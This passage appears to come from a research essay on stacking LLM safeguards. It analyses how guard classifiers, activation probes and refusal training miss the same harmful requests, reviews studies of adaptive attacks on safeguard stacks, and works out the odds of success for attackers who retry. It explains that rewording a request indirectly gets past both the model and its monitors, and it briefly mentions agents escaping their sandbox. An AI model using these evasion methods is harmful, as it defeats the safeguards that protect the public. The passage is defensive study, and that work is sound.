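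They describe three ways to make redundant defences differ. *Separation* keeps the defences away from common causes of failure, for example by preventing the teams that build them from sharing misunderstandings. OpenAI does something like this when it keeps its refusal training for biology apart from its classifier training. Separation can at best approach independence, because the layers still receive the same inputs. *Forced diversity* makes the designers use different methods, in the hope that each method will have difficulty with different things. *Tailored diversity* requires more knowledge, because the designer has to find out which attacks tend to get past the existing layers and build the next one to be strong against those.

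Choosing the layers with the best individual scores is therefore a poor way to assemble a stack. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of an attack, and the easy and hard requests illustrate it. If a second layer misses 10% of requests overall but does badly on the same hard requests as the first, the joint miss rate is 6.8%. A layer that misses 20% of every kind of request has twice the miss rate on its own, but adding it to the first layer lowers the joint miss rate to 2%.

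The same paper suggests a sounder way to multiply. A developer can sort attacks into types, multiply the two layers' miss rates within each type, and average the products, weighted by how common each type is. This is valid if at least one layer has a roughly constant miss rate within each type. The 6.8% figure was calculated this way, with two types. But the method requires miss rates for each type, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that people who test intrusion detectors often report only an average. It also requires knowing how common each type is, which attackers decide.

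Even after a developer has made the layers differ, repairs can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this problem in software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A developer who trains every safeguard on the same known jailbreaks runs a similar risk. Each layer improves, but the attacks that still work are increasingly ones that no layer was trained on.

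An attacker can also look for whatever the defences have in common. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. Having to guess a separate password for each server makes the attacker's work thirteen times as great, but if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, the extra servers add almost no work.

Something similar seems to happen across AI developers. Researchers in Italy found that a single change of writing style could get harmful answers from 31 AI systems, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review. The report attributes such weaknesses to the leading companies' use of the same basic techniques. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that Claude has many layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is true of any stack whose layers are not perfectly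 correlated, even one with an effective number of 1.17. A shared weakness in 31 models' training makes independence a less natural assumption, although it does not show that the classifiers around those models have the same weakness.

### A thousand tries

Even a stack with a joint miss rate of 0.1% is vulnerable to attackers who can keep trying. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The result is the same whether one person makes all the attempts or 1,000 people make one each. To hold the chance of a success over 1,000 attempts to 1%, the stack would need a joint miss rate of about one in 100,000.

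Banning accounts helps against a lone attacker, who would need 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts if the developer closed each one after 50. It helps much less against 1,000 strangers, none of whom behaves suspiciously for long.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and the dependence can help or hinder the attacker. Littlewood and colleagues describe a follow-up to the missile experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail. The altered inputs made it fail again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. If gaps in safeguards vary as much, one successful jailbreak might stop working when the attacker changes a word, while another might work in almost every variation.

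An average success rate of 0.1% can therefore conceal very different situations. Suppose 1% of requests get through on one attempt in ten, and the other 99% never get through. Somebody who repeats a request from the 99% will get nothing, even after 1,000 attempts. Somebody who repeats one from the 1% has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts. An attacker who sends 1,000 different requests, chosen at random, again has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a success also shows the attacker where to try next.

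So the 63% overstates the danger from blind repetition and understates the danger from people who learn.

### What the doubters recommend

One recommendation is to look for a single strong argument for safety that is easy to check, and to prefer it to several weaker ones that seem to support one another. Suppose a dangerous model runs only on a computer in one locked laboratory, with no outside connection. The argument that a stranger cannot misuse it is short, and a reviewer can check it by inspecting the locks and cables, without predicting how a stranger might word a request.

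This preference is partly due to complexity. Each extra component can interact with the others and gives a reviewer more to understand before being confident in the whole. Sometimes an extra component also gives the attacker another way in. Littlewood and Strigini describe servers where an attacker who corrupts one can subvert the entire set, so adding servers makes the set weaker.

Money spent on a new layer is also money not spent on improving an old one. Adding a second layer to the one that misses 82% of hard requests lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 6.8% if the same requests are hard for both. Halving the first layer's misses on hard requests instead would lower the overall rate to 5.9%, and an attacker who sent only hard requests would succeed 41% of the time, compared with 67% against the two layers. However, halving those misses may be much more difficult than adding a layer.

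Strong arguments of this kind are scarce, however, especially for a model meant for public use. They can also be wrong. The claim that a model cannot reach anything outside its sandbox is short and looks easy to check, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026. The calculation about undiscovered defects therefore applies to arguments as well as filters, and a mediocre second layer is worth having if the same mistake would not defeat it too.

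The other recommendation is to keep defence in depth but use only a few safeguards of different kinds. A good sign that safeguards differ is that they rely on different facts, as a guard classifier and a supplier who checks reagent orders do. This approach is close to Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity. It is the better advice for a public chatbot, where a simple argument is unlikely to be enough. Someone still has to measure whether the safeguards miss different requests, because the programs in the missile experiment failed together through faults that looked unrelated.

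### How much a correlated layer still helps

People who favour stacking have a good reply to all this. Correlation shrinks the benefit of a layer without necessarily removing it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put it in mathematical form, adding a second layer reduces the joint miss rate by

p₁ × (1 − the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses)

This is above zero whenever the second layer catches anything that the first one lets through. Perfect independence was never necessary for that.

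The missile experiment supports the reply fairly well. Knight and Leveson's single programs failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million cases. Multiplying would therefore have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40, but the groups were still about 17 times more reliable than the single programs. In the NASA study, groups of three cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that some groups of three in the missile experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

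In those experiments, however, nobody chose the inputs to make the programs fail. The reply looks weaker when an attacker sends only the hard requests. One layer lets through 82% of them, two similar layers 67%, and three 55%. If each attempt is independent, the attacker needs 1.2 attempts on average to beat one layer and 1.8 to beat three. The two extra layers still reduce the share of ordinary harmful requests that get through from 10% to 5.5%, but this attacker needs less than one extra attempt on average, and the layers may also turn away legitimate users.

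If the developer instead adds one layer that misses 20% of every kind of request, the attacker needs about six attempts. The attacker can still make these in an afternoon, but the people monitoring the account have about six times as many failures to notice as they would with the three similar layers.

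## Whether different safeguards miss the same requests

Finding out whether safeguards miss the same requests requires running several of them on one set of harmful requests and recording which requests each lets through. Several studies published in 2026 did this, or came close to it, for the safeguards around language models. They used fixed sets of requests, which did not change in response to the safeguards. The tests were therefore easier for the safeguards than a real attack, but any overlap is harder to dismiss because nobody was looking for requests that several safeguards would miss.

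### Counting the requests that the model would answer

Developers usually judge a guard classifier or a probe by its *recall*, the share of harmful requests that it flags. This can be misleading, because the protected model would refuse many of those requests anyway. Suppose that a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A classifier that flags all 900 and none of the 100 has a recall of 90%, but users still get all 100 harmful answers. A classifier that flags 80 of the 100 and only 300 of the 900 has a recall of 38%, but it cuts the harmful answers from 100 to 20.

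Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measures recall on the requests that the model would answer. If refusal training is one layer and the classifier another, then

joint miss rate = share of requests the model answers × (1 − recall on those requests)

and recall on the whole list does not enter into it. Karne goes a little further and holds that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing. That is slightly too strong, since the alarm may help a reviewer notice a persistent user, and a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time.

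Many requests that look malicious never get a harmful answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models that anyone can download. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) got a harmful answer from any of the models. Part of this gap arises because two of the four prompt sources used the label for attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request was harmful.

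The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. A classifier that blocks the prompts one model fails on may therefore add little protection to another, so a developer has to test it with the model it will protect.

### The same request worded three ways

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to write three versions of each: an indirect one, which only implies the aim; a direct one, which states it; and a blunt one, which states it without any softening. Two language models checked that the three versions of each request asked for the same thing, and two people who reviewed 100 of these triplets agreed in 97% and 100% of cases.

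The main target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sent it every version of each request eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one.

To check whether the softer requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne had the replies graded against the original requests. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one reply was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, and human reviewers who looked at 200 of the replies rated nearly all of them harmful.

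Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four are guard classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three use Gemma's activations. They are a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns which tokens to give more weight) and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its average state on known harmful and harmless prompts. All seven saw only the request, and Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless user messages. The results for the indirect versions were:

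| Monitor | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

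The guard classifiers caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. A common summary score, the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful request above a random harmless message, does not show this difference. WildGuard scores 96% on this measure for indirect harmful requests, but at the 1% threshold it misses more than half of the requests that Gemma answers.

The requests Gemma refused may be more serious than the ones it answered, which could explain why the classifiers caught more of them. But when Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the four classifiers, the ratio was above one in every category, from about 1.1 to 1.9. It also stayed above one when Karne raised the permitted false positive rate to 10%. With a second target, Qwen3-32B, the ratios for the indirect versions ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. The evidence is weakest for gpt-oss-safeguard,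 whose ratio on indirect requests is close to one for both models, although on the direct versions it was twice as likely to catch a request Gemma refused as one Gemma answered.

### Stacking the monitors

A developer can run two monitors and block a request if either flags it. With each at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard flag that many by itself, it missed 116, so adding WildGuard caught only eight more requests at the same rate of false alarms.

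Karne then set every stack to the same 1% false positive rate. No pair that blocked when either monitor flagged beat the best single monitor. The closest pair, again WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163. All seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' rankings instead beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

These comparisons are imprecise. The 95% interval around the best pair's 163 runs from 145 to 180, which includes the single monitor's 153. That monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, also changed its verdict on between 17% and 25% of requests from one run to another, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs. Karne therefore found no sign that the best pair is better than one monitor, but the result does not show that it is worse.

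Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their misses were independent, but the excess was small, and correlated failure is not the main reason stacking didn't work. The excess was largest for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which together missed 203 of the 344 requests, compared with an expected 180. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the expected number is 149. Even if misses had been independent, the best pair would have beaten gpt-oss-safeguard alone by only four requests.

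Adding a second monitor helps little, mostly because of false positives. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless messages flag between 1.5% and 1.9% together, so they mostly flag different ones. To bring a pair back to 1%, Karne had to make both monitors less sensitive, and each then missed more requests. WildGuard misses 177 of the 344 requests at a false positive rate of 1%, but 221 at 0.5%. A pair beats a single monitor only if the second catches more than the first loses this way, and on these requests the second could barely make up the loss.

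Multiplying miss rates can still underestimate how many requests get past both safeguards, even though the excess here is small. The 344 requests are a selected group, and most of the monitors find them hard. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each catch 99% of the blunt requests but miss 46% and 60% of the indirect ones. On a test with equal numbers of blunt and indirect requests, their average miss rates would be about 23.5% and 30.5%, and multiplying these predicts that 7% get past both. If the two classifiers are independent within each type of request, nearly 14% would get past both. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty for software.

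Refusal training is also a layer, and Karne's figures show how it combines with each monitor. Gemma answers 53% of the indirect requests and the attention probe misses 55%. If these failures were independent, 29% of the requests would get past both, but about 41% do. The correlation between the model's misses and the monitor's is between 0.4 and 0.5 for the three monitors that use activations, and roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the four guard classifiers. A probe uses the same internal state that the model's own refusal depends on, which may be why the two fail together. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches the result in its title by comparing such monitors with the model itself at the same rate of false alarms.

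### How plainly a request states its aim

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how far each request's activations in Gemma lie along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, in standard deviations of the harmless prompts. The blunt requests that Gemma refused averaged 4.9, and the indirect ones that it answered averaged 1.2. Rewording the 344 blunt requests into a form that Gemma answered lowered the reading by 3.8 on average, without changing what was requested. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to the same reading, so it tends to catch the requests that Gemma refuses and miss those that Gemma answers.

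Qwen3Guard is a separate network with no access to Gemma's activations, but its internal reading fell too. In each of a band of Qwen3Guard's layers, Karne computed the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added that change while the classifier processed indirect requests, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, but a change computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

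So bluntness alone can change this classifier's output, even when it has nothing to do with harm. Karne says the experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since it covers only one classifier and one kind of intervention.

*GLiGuard* (2026) gives some independent support, based on false alarms rather than missed requests. Its developers checked their guard classifier's mistakes by hand and found that it had flagged harmless prompts that used alarming words figuratively, because it reacted to the words and neglected the context.

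Classifiers that read the model's answers can share shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine guard classifiers from six families for one such shortcut and traces it to the training data, where a certain style of response to harmful prompts was almost always labelled "harmless".

Further training can remove a shared cause of this kind, but it can also make the classifier flag more harmless requests. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197, of which Gemma answers 105 in their indirect form. With the threshold kept at a 1% false positive rate, recall on those 105 was 24% before the extra training. Training on the harmful requests in their original wording raised it to 42%, and training on all three versions raised it to 98%. But the classifier then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, because every indirect example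 in its training had been harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions cut that to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%.

The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless prompts that contain a violent word in an innocent sense. The retrained classifier flagged 9.4% of them, up from 0.4%. Adding safe examples that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy, hardly reduced these false alarms and undid the improvement on other harmful test sets, apparently because the added examples were themselves indirect and taught the classifier to treat indirect wording as safe. A more careful version used harmless examples with violent words at every level of directness and penalized changes to the classifier's earlier scores on harmless text. This reduced the false alarms to 4.8%, with recall at 88%.

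Karne's stacking tests used the monitors before this training. Pairing a retrained classifier with an ordinary one might well work better, since the retrained one should do well on exactly the requests that the ordinary one misses. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity.

### A probe and a classifier that differ

Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to stacking safeguards. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external guard classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's let fewer attacks through than using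 either alone, when each setup refused 0.1% of ordinary messages. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly.

The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Anthropic claims only that a probe and a text classifier err more independently than two text classifiers do, and Karne's results lean slightly the same way. Pairs of guard classifiers missed on average 9.5 more of the 344 requests than they would have if their errors were independent, and pairs of monitors that use activations missed 15 more. Mixed pairs, with one of each, missed only 7 more, and the only four pairs that missed fewer than independence predicts were all mixed. These differences are well within the noise, but they don't contradict Anthropic's claim.

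The studies differ on how much a second monitor helps. Of several plausible reasons, the most important is probably that the monitors read different text. Karne's monitors read only the request, and the weakness Karne found they share is in how the request is worded. Anthropic's monitors read the whole exchange. A useful answer has to contain the harmful detail, however gently the request is worded, so a classifier that reads the answer has less need to infer the user's aim from the question.

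Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained five classifiers on prompts together with answers, then tested them with and without the answers. All five had much higher average precision with the answers. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful exchanges a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Four of the five scored 0.38 to 0.51 on the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the answer. Llama Guard 3 went from 0.05 to 0.89, but that jump probably exaggerates the benefit, since the classifier was trained with answers and then tested without them. About the first third of the answer was enough to recover most of the performance.

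Training data is another difference. Anthropic trained its probe and its external classifiers on the same distribution of examples, all about one narrow domain, and the probe learned from labels produced by another fine-tuned classifier. Such similar training should make their errors more alike, so it is encouraging that the probe's errors still differed. Karne's guard classifiers are general-purpose products from four organisations. Their training overlaps less obviously, although WildGuard and the three monitors that use activations all draw on the same public collection of prompts. WildGuard shares 15 to 19 more misses with each of those monitors than independent errors would predict, while gpt-oss-safeguard's shared misses with them are within three of that prediction. This fits the idea that common data causes common misses, but WildGuard also shares many misses with Qwen3Guard, so the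 overlap may have some other cause.

The two studies also barely overlap in subject matter. Karne's requests cover violence, fraud, harassment, drugs and misinformation. The language model that produced the three versions refused 29 of the original requests, mostly biological ones, and Karne dropped them. Technical questions about weapons may have more distinctive content than questions about fraud, and so be easier to recognise when worded more softly, but neither study tested this.

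The studies also use different statistics. Karne counts requests that both monitors miss. Anthropic reports Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges from least to most suspicious, not whether they miss the same ones. If two classifiers both missed the same 14 of 1,000 attacks and ranked the other 986 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would be only about 0.04. Anthropic's best probe missed a similar share of attacks, about 1.4%, so nearly all of the rank correlation comes from attacks that the probe catches.

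The drop in successful attacks after averaging is better evidence that the combination is useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks both classifiers missed. Averaging can reduce false alarms that only one classifier raises, which allows a lower threshold that can catch attacks both classifiers had narrowly missed. Anthropic also chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges it used for the test, but that matters little here because equal weights did almost as well.

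Google DeepMind's results fall somewhere between these two. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and like Karne they looked only at the request. They compared their chosen probe, which reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Flash itself, prompted separately to classify the request. Each missed 8.6% of short attack requests. These may or may not have been the same requests, but the results on other kinds of attack suggest that the two have different weaknesses. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%. It did worse on attacks spread over several turns (26% against 14%) and on attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them (42% against 21%).

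Kramár and colleagues combined the probe and Flash in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash and made fewer errors than either did alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms most heavily. The error bars are wide and overlap, so this result is only suggestive. It still shows why a developer should compare layers by type of attack, because a single average would have put the probe and Flash close together and hidden most of what each could add.

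### Different models and different evidence

If shared misses came mainly from using the same model twice, buying a classifier from another company would solve the problem. Research on language models as judges suggests otherwise. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests a panel of nine on general evaluation questions with known answers, not on harmful requests. It converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes. For k judges, the standard formula is

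n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the formula gives n = 2.18. This measure differs from the effective number of layers, which uses the joint miss rate. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if they erred independently. The formula implies that more judges of the same kind would add very little, because n approaches 1/r as k grows. A hundred such judges would count for fewer than 2.6 votes.

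A panel of ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, at 3.51 votes. But changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point in training was not enough to remove the shared errors. Guard classifiers are mostly language models too, and they may have more in common than these judges do, since they often learn from the same few public collections of harmful prompts.

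Some of the overlap in any such test may come from incorrect labels. If 20 of 1,000 requests labelled harmful are actually harmless, two perfect classifiers will both let those 20 through, and the test will record 20 shared misses and a correlation of 1. *GLiGuard* reports that a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors came from doubtful labels. Labelling errors are unlikely to have affected Karne's result much, because human reviewers confirmed that the replies were harmful. But a developer who measures correlation on a public dataset without checking its labels could easily overestimate it.

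Adding a different kind of safeguard is a more promising way to get independent misses. In Yang's October 2026 tests, a fixed set of rules and a language-model judge missed requests almost independently, whereas pairs of judges shared many misses. But even very different methods can have something in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who measured correlations under attack, point out that the safeguards in their stack all surround the same model, whose safe behaviour depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. A check on the customer's identity doesn't depend on that model.

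## What an adaptive attacker does to a stack

The studies that counted shared misses used fixed requests. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported how an automated, adaptive attacker fared against seven safeguards, both individually and as a stack.

### Seven safeguards around a weak model

The model they protected, Vicuna-7B, is a small open model from 2023 that gives harmful answers fairly easily. They chose it for that reason, since the stack had to fail sometimes for them to see whether its layers fail together. They repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size and year that refuses much more often.

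One of the seven safeguards is a guard classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. Two are activation probes, one in the middle of the network and the other nearer the start. Two are filters that need little compute and check the prompt, one for text to which the model assigns low probability and the other for unusual tokens. Another is a standing instruction that reminds the model to refuse. The last runs several slightly garbled copies of the prompt, which is meant to break a finely tuned attack, and returns an answer from the majority. Each probe and filter had a threshold chosen to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

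The attacker tried to get the model to produce 100 harmful behaviours taken from a public test set. A behaviour is something a user might want from the model, and many different prompts could ask for it. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced and searched for prompts that got past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times from different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful.

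### Three meanings of failing together

Once attackers adapt, the question of whether two layers fail together can mean three things:

- Can an attacker obtain the same behaviour past each layer, using a different prompt for each? (behaviour-level co-vulnerability)
- Do both layers miss the same prompt? (prompt-level co-failure)
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled stack? (assembled-stack residual)

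Testing two layers separately can make the same pair look useless or perfect, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose an attacker wants the forbidden lemon cake recipe and finds one prompt that gets past the input check and another that gets past the output check. Both layers are vulnerable on that behaviour, but if each would have caught the prompt that beat the other, no prompt so far beats both. Neither result shows whether the attacker could find a third prompt that passes both checks. The only way to find out is to attack both layers together, especially since one may alter the prompt before the next sees it.

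The formula for the joint miss rate assumes that every layer sees the same prompt. A researcher who attacks each layer separately and puts the resulting correlation into this formula therefore does not measure how often a single prompt gets past all the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their study made this mistake.

### Which layers stopped anything

They used two kinds of automated attack. The first tried 720 candidate prompts for each behaviour, and the second typically tried 24. The table gives the attack success rate for each safeguard on Vicuna and the share of 100 harmless prompts that the model failed to answer with that safeguard in place.

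| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Reminder to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Garbled-copies vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. The garbled-copies vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Each search against a safeguard started from prompts that already worked on the bare model, so it had more search time than the undefended search. The two figures of 75% therefore don't mean that those safeguards helped the attacker.

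Some of the ineffective layers would have looked excellent in an easier test. The middle probe flagged 89 of the 100 harmful prompts as originally written, but none of the prompts that the first attack produced. The improbable-text filter caught every prompt from an older, widely known attack, but none from the new one.

The guard classifier has a similar weakness. The second attack got past it 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the first attack's budget. About 78% of these attempts failed with no safeguard and 81% failed with the guard, so the guard made no measurable difference against the second attack alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed are therefore too generous when they cite the 81% as evidence that the guard is not useless.

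But an attacker can use both methods, so it is fairer to count the cases where at least one succeeded. With no safeguard, that was 228 of 300 cases, or 76%. With the guard, it was 64, or 21%. The guard is still by far the best of the seven layers, but an attacker with both methods gets past it seven times as often as an attacker with only the first. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warned in a case study that the choice of attack can make tests of a monitor misleading.

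The reminder to refuse shows the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the first attack but was the best layer against the second, which succeeded only 7% of the time. This is the study's most encouraging result for stacking, because it suggests that different layers can stop different attacks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the second attack might have beaten the reminder too with a larger budget. The reminder also made the model refuse 39% of harmless prompts, so part of its success may be general reluctance to answer.

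### Attacking a model with no safeguards

The six safeguards other than the guard classifier form 15 pairs. For each pair, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the lists of behaviours that the first attack got past each safeguard. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

To find out how much of this was due to the safeguards, they ran the same attack three times against the bare model and correlated the results. The three correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Shared flaws in the safeguards cannot explain this agreement, because there were no safeguards. Some behaviours are easier to get out of Vicuna than others, and the attack repeatedly succeeds on those.

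Only five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.62, and the highest exceeded it by 0.026. The three control runs differed from one another by more than three times that much. So the experiment gives no sign that any two safeguards fail together because of how they work. It does not show that they are independent either, since independent safeguards would have correlations near zero. The pairs that include the guard had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11, but mostly because the guard stopped so many attempts that there was little left to correlate.

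When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily the bare model produced each behaviour, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards share only the difficulty of the behaviours predicts a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed figure. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of shared difficulty for software in 1985. The same adjustment removed less of the correlation in the tests that used the second attack (48%) or Llama-2 (34%).

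They had expected the shared model to explain the correlation, since a prompt that disturbs it might disturb several safeguards at once. Their results don't rule this out, but testing it would require changing the model's safety training while leaving the safeguards alone. The choice of behaviours and the shared grader might also account for some of the remaining correlation.

The control itself needs repeating. On Llama-2, stopping at two runs would have meant reporting a firm result that was due to luck. The first two runs correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and the individual values varied too widely for the comparison to be useful.

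This makes it hard to choose layers by correlation, because a ranking of these pairs from least to most correlated would largely reflect noise.

### Sending every layer the same prompts

To test whether the layers miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches (one for each safeguard and one for the bare model) and sent all 800 to every safeguard. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. The unusual-token filter blocked 7, the middle probe 30, and the guard classifier 786.

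A very high correlation between two layers can mean that they share a flaw or that neither has any effect. Sending the same prompts to the bare model can distinguish these cases. If a safeguard's results match the bare model's, the safeguard had no effect.

On Llama-2, this check showed a more misleading case. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, and its results still correlated at 0.965 with the bare model's. Many of the 295 prompts that the unusual-token filter blocked would have worked. Karne found the same problem with fixed requests, where monitors mostly caught requests the model would have refused anyway. The problem evidently persists when the prompts come from an adaptive attacker.

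### Attacking the assembled stack

The first attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven layers and 3.0% of the time against the guard classifier alone. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard and attacked the other six layers together.

The attack on the whole stack succeeded for 57% of behaviours. The best single layer, the garbled-copies vote, had let through 65% on its own. A developer who had only tested the layers separately would have predicted 47%, the share of behaviours that the attacker had obtained past every one of the six layers in those tests. The five extra layers lowered the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with the predicted reduction of about 17. Even that gain is uncertain, because the 95% intervals around the 57% and the 65% overlap.

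They also attacked four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger member alone. In the closest case, the pair let through 72.3% and its stronger member 72.0%. Each pair contained at least one layer that had done nothing against this attack by itself, and a developer should not expect such a layer to improve a stack. The results don't show what happens when both layers work.

Why was the prediction too low? Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to layers that interact once they run together. Chance probably explains a good part of it. An attack that succeeds in one run may fail in the next, and a behaviour counts towards the prediction only if the attack succeeded in every separate run. With two runs against the bare model, a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, the joint success rate would be

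0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The method would predict a 67% attack success rate against a "stack" with no safeguards, when the true rate is 74%. For three of the four pairs, the prediction was between 65% and 67%, almost exactly what chance alone would give. With six runs, bad luck is more likely, so the prediction should fall further. Whatever the cause, separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

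Llama-2 showed the same pattern with lower success rates. The attack succeeded 15% of the time against the bare model, 6.3% against the six layers together, and 5.3% against the best of the six alone. The separate tests had predicted 1.3% for the six together. The attack never succeeded in 300 attempts against all seven layers, which Alotaibi and Ahmed report as no success within their search budget rather than a success rate of zero.

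The prompts that the attacker found while trying to beat the garbled-copies vote on Llama-2 also worked on the bare model 42% of the time. The search aimed directly at the bare model had managed only 15%. That 15% underestimated what the same attacker could do, and nothing in the direct search would have revealed this.

The interaction between layers is much clearer for false refusals. When the seven layers were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. These harmless prompts involve no search, and the gap was identical in all three repetitions. The reminder to refuse and the garbled-copies vote both change what the model generates, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

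The stack that held the attack success rate to 2.3% also refused 398 prompts from another set of 400 harmless ones, chosen because models tend to mistake them for harmful prompts. The bare model already refused 16% of this set, and ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but hardly anyone could use the stack for sensitive questions. The thresholds flagged 1% of ordinary instructions, which gave no indication that the refusal rate on this set would be so high.

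### How far these results carry over

None of these percentages is an estimate for a commercial product. Vicuna is a weak model by 2026 standards and its guard classifier is general-purpose, whereas Astra's stack has classifiers made for that model. Finding five of seven layers ineffective in one research stack is not evidence that Astra's layers are ineffective.

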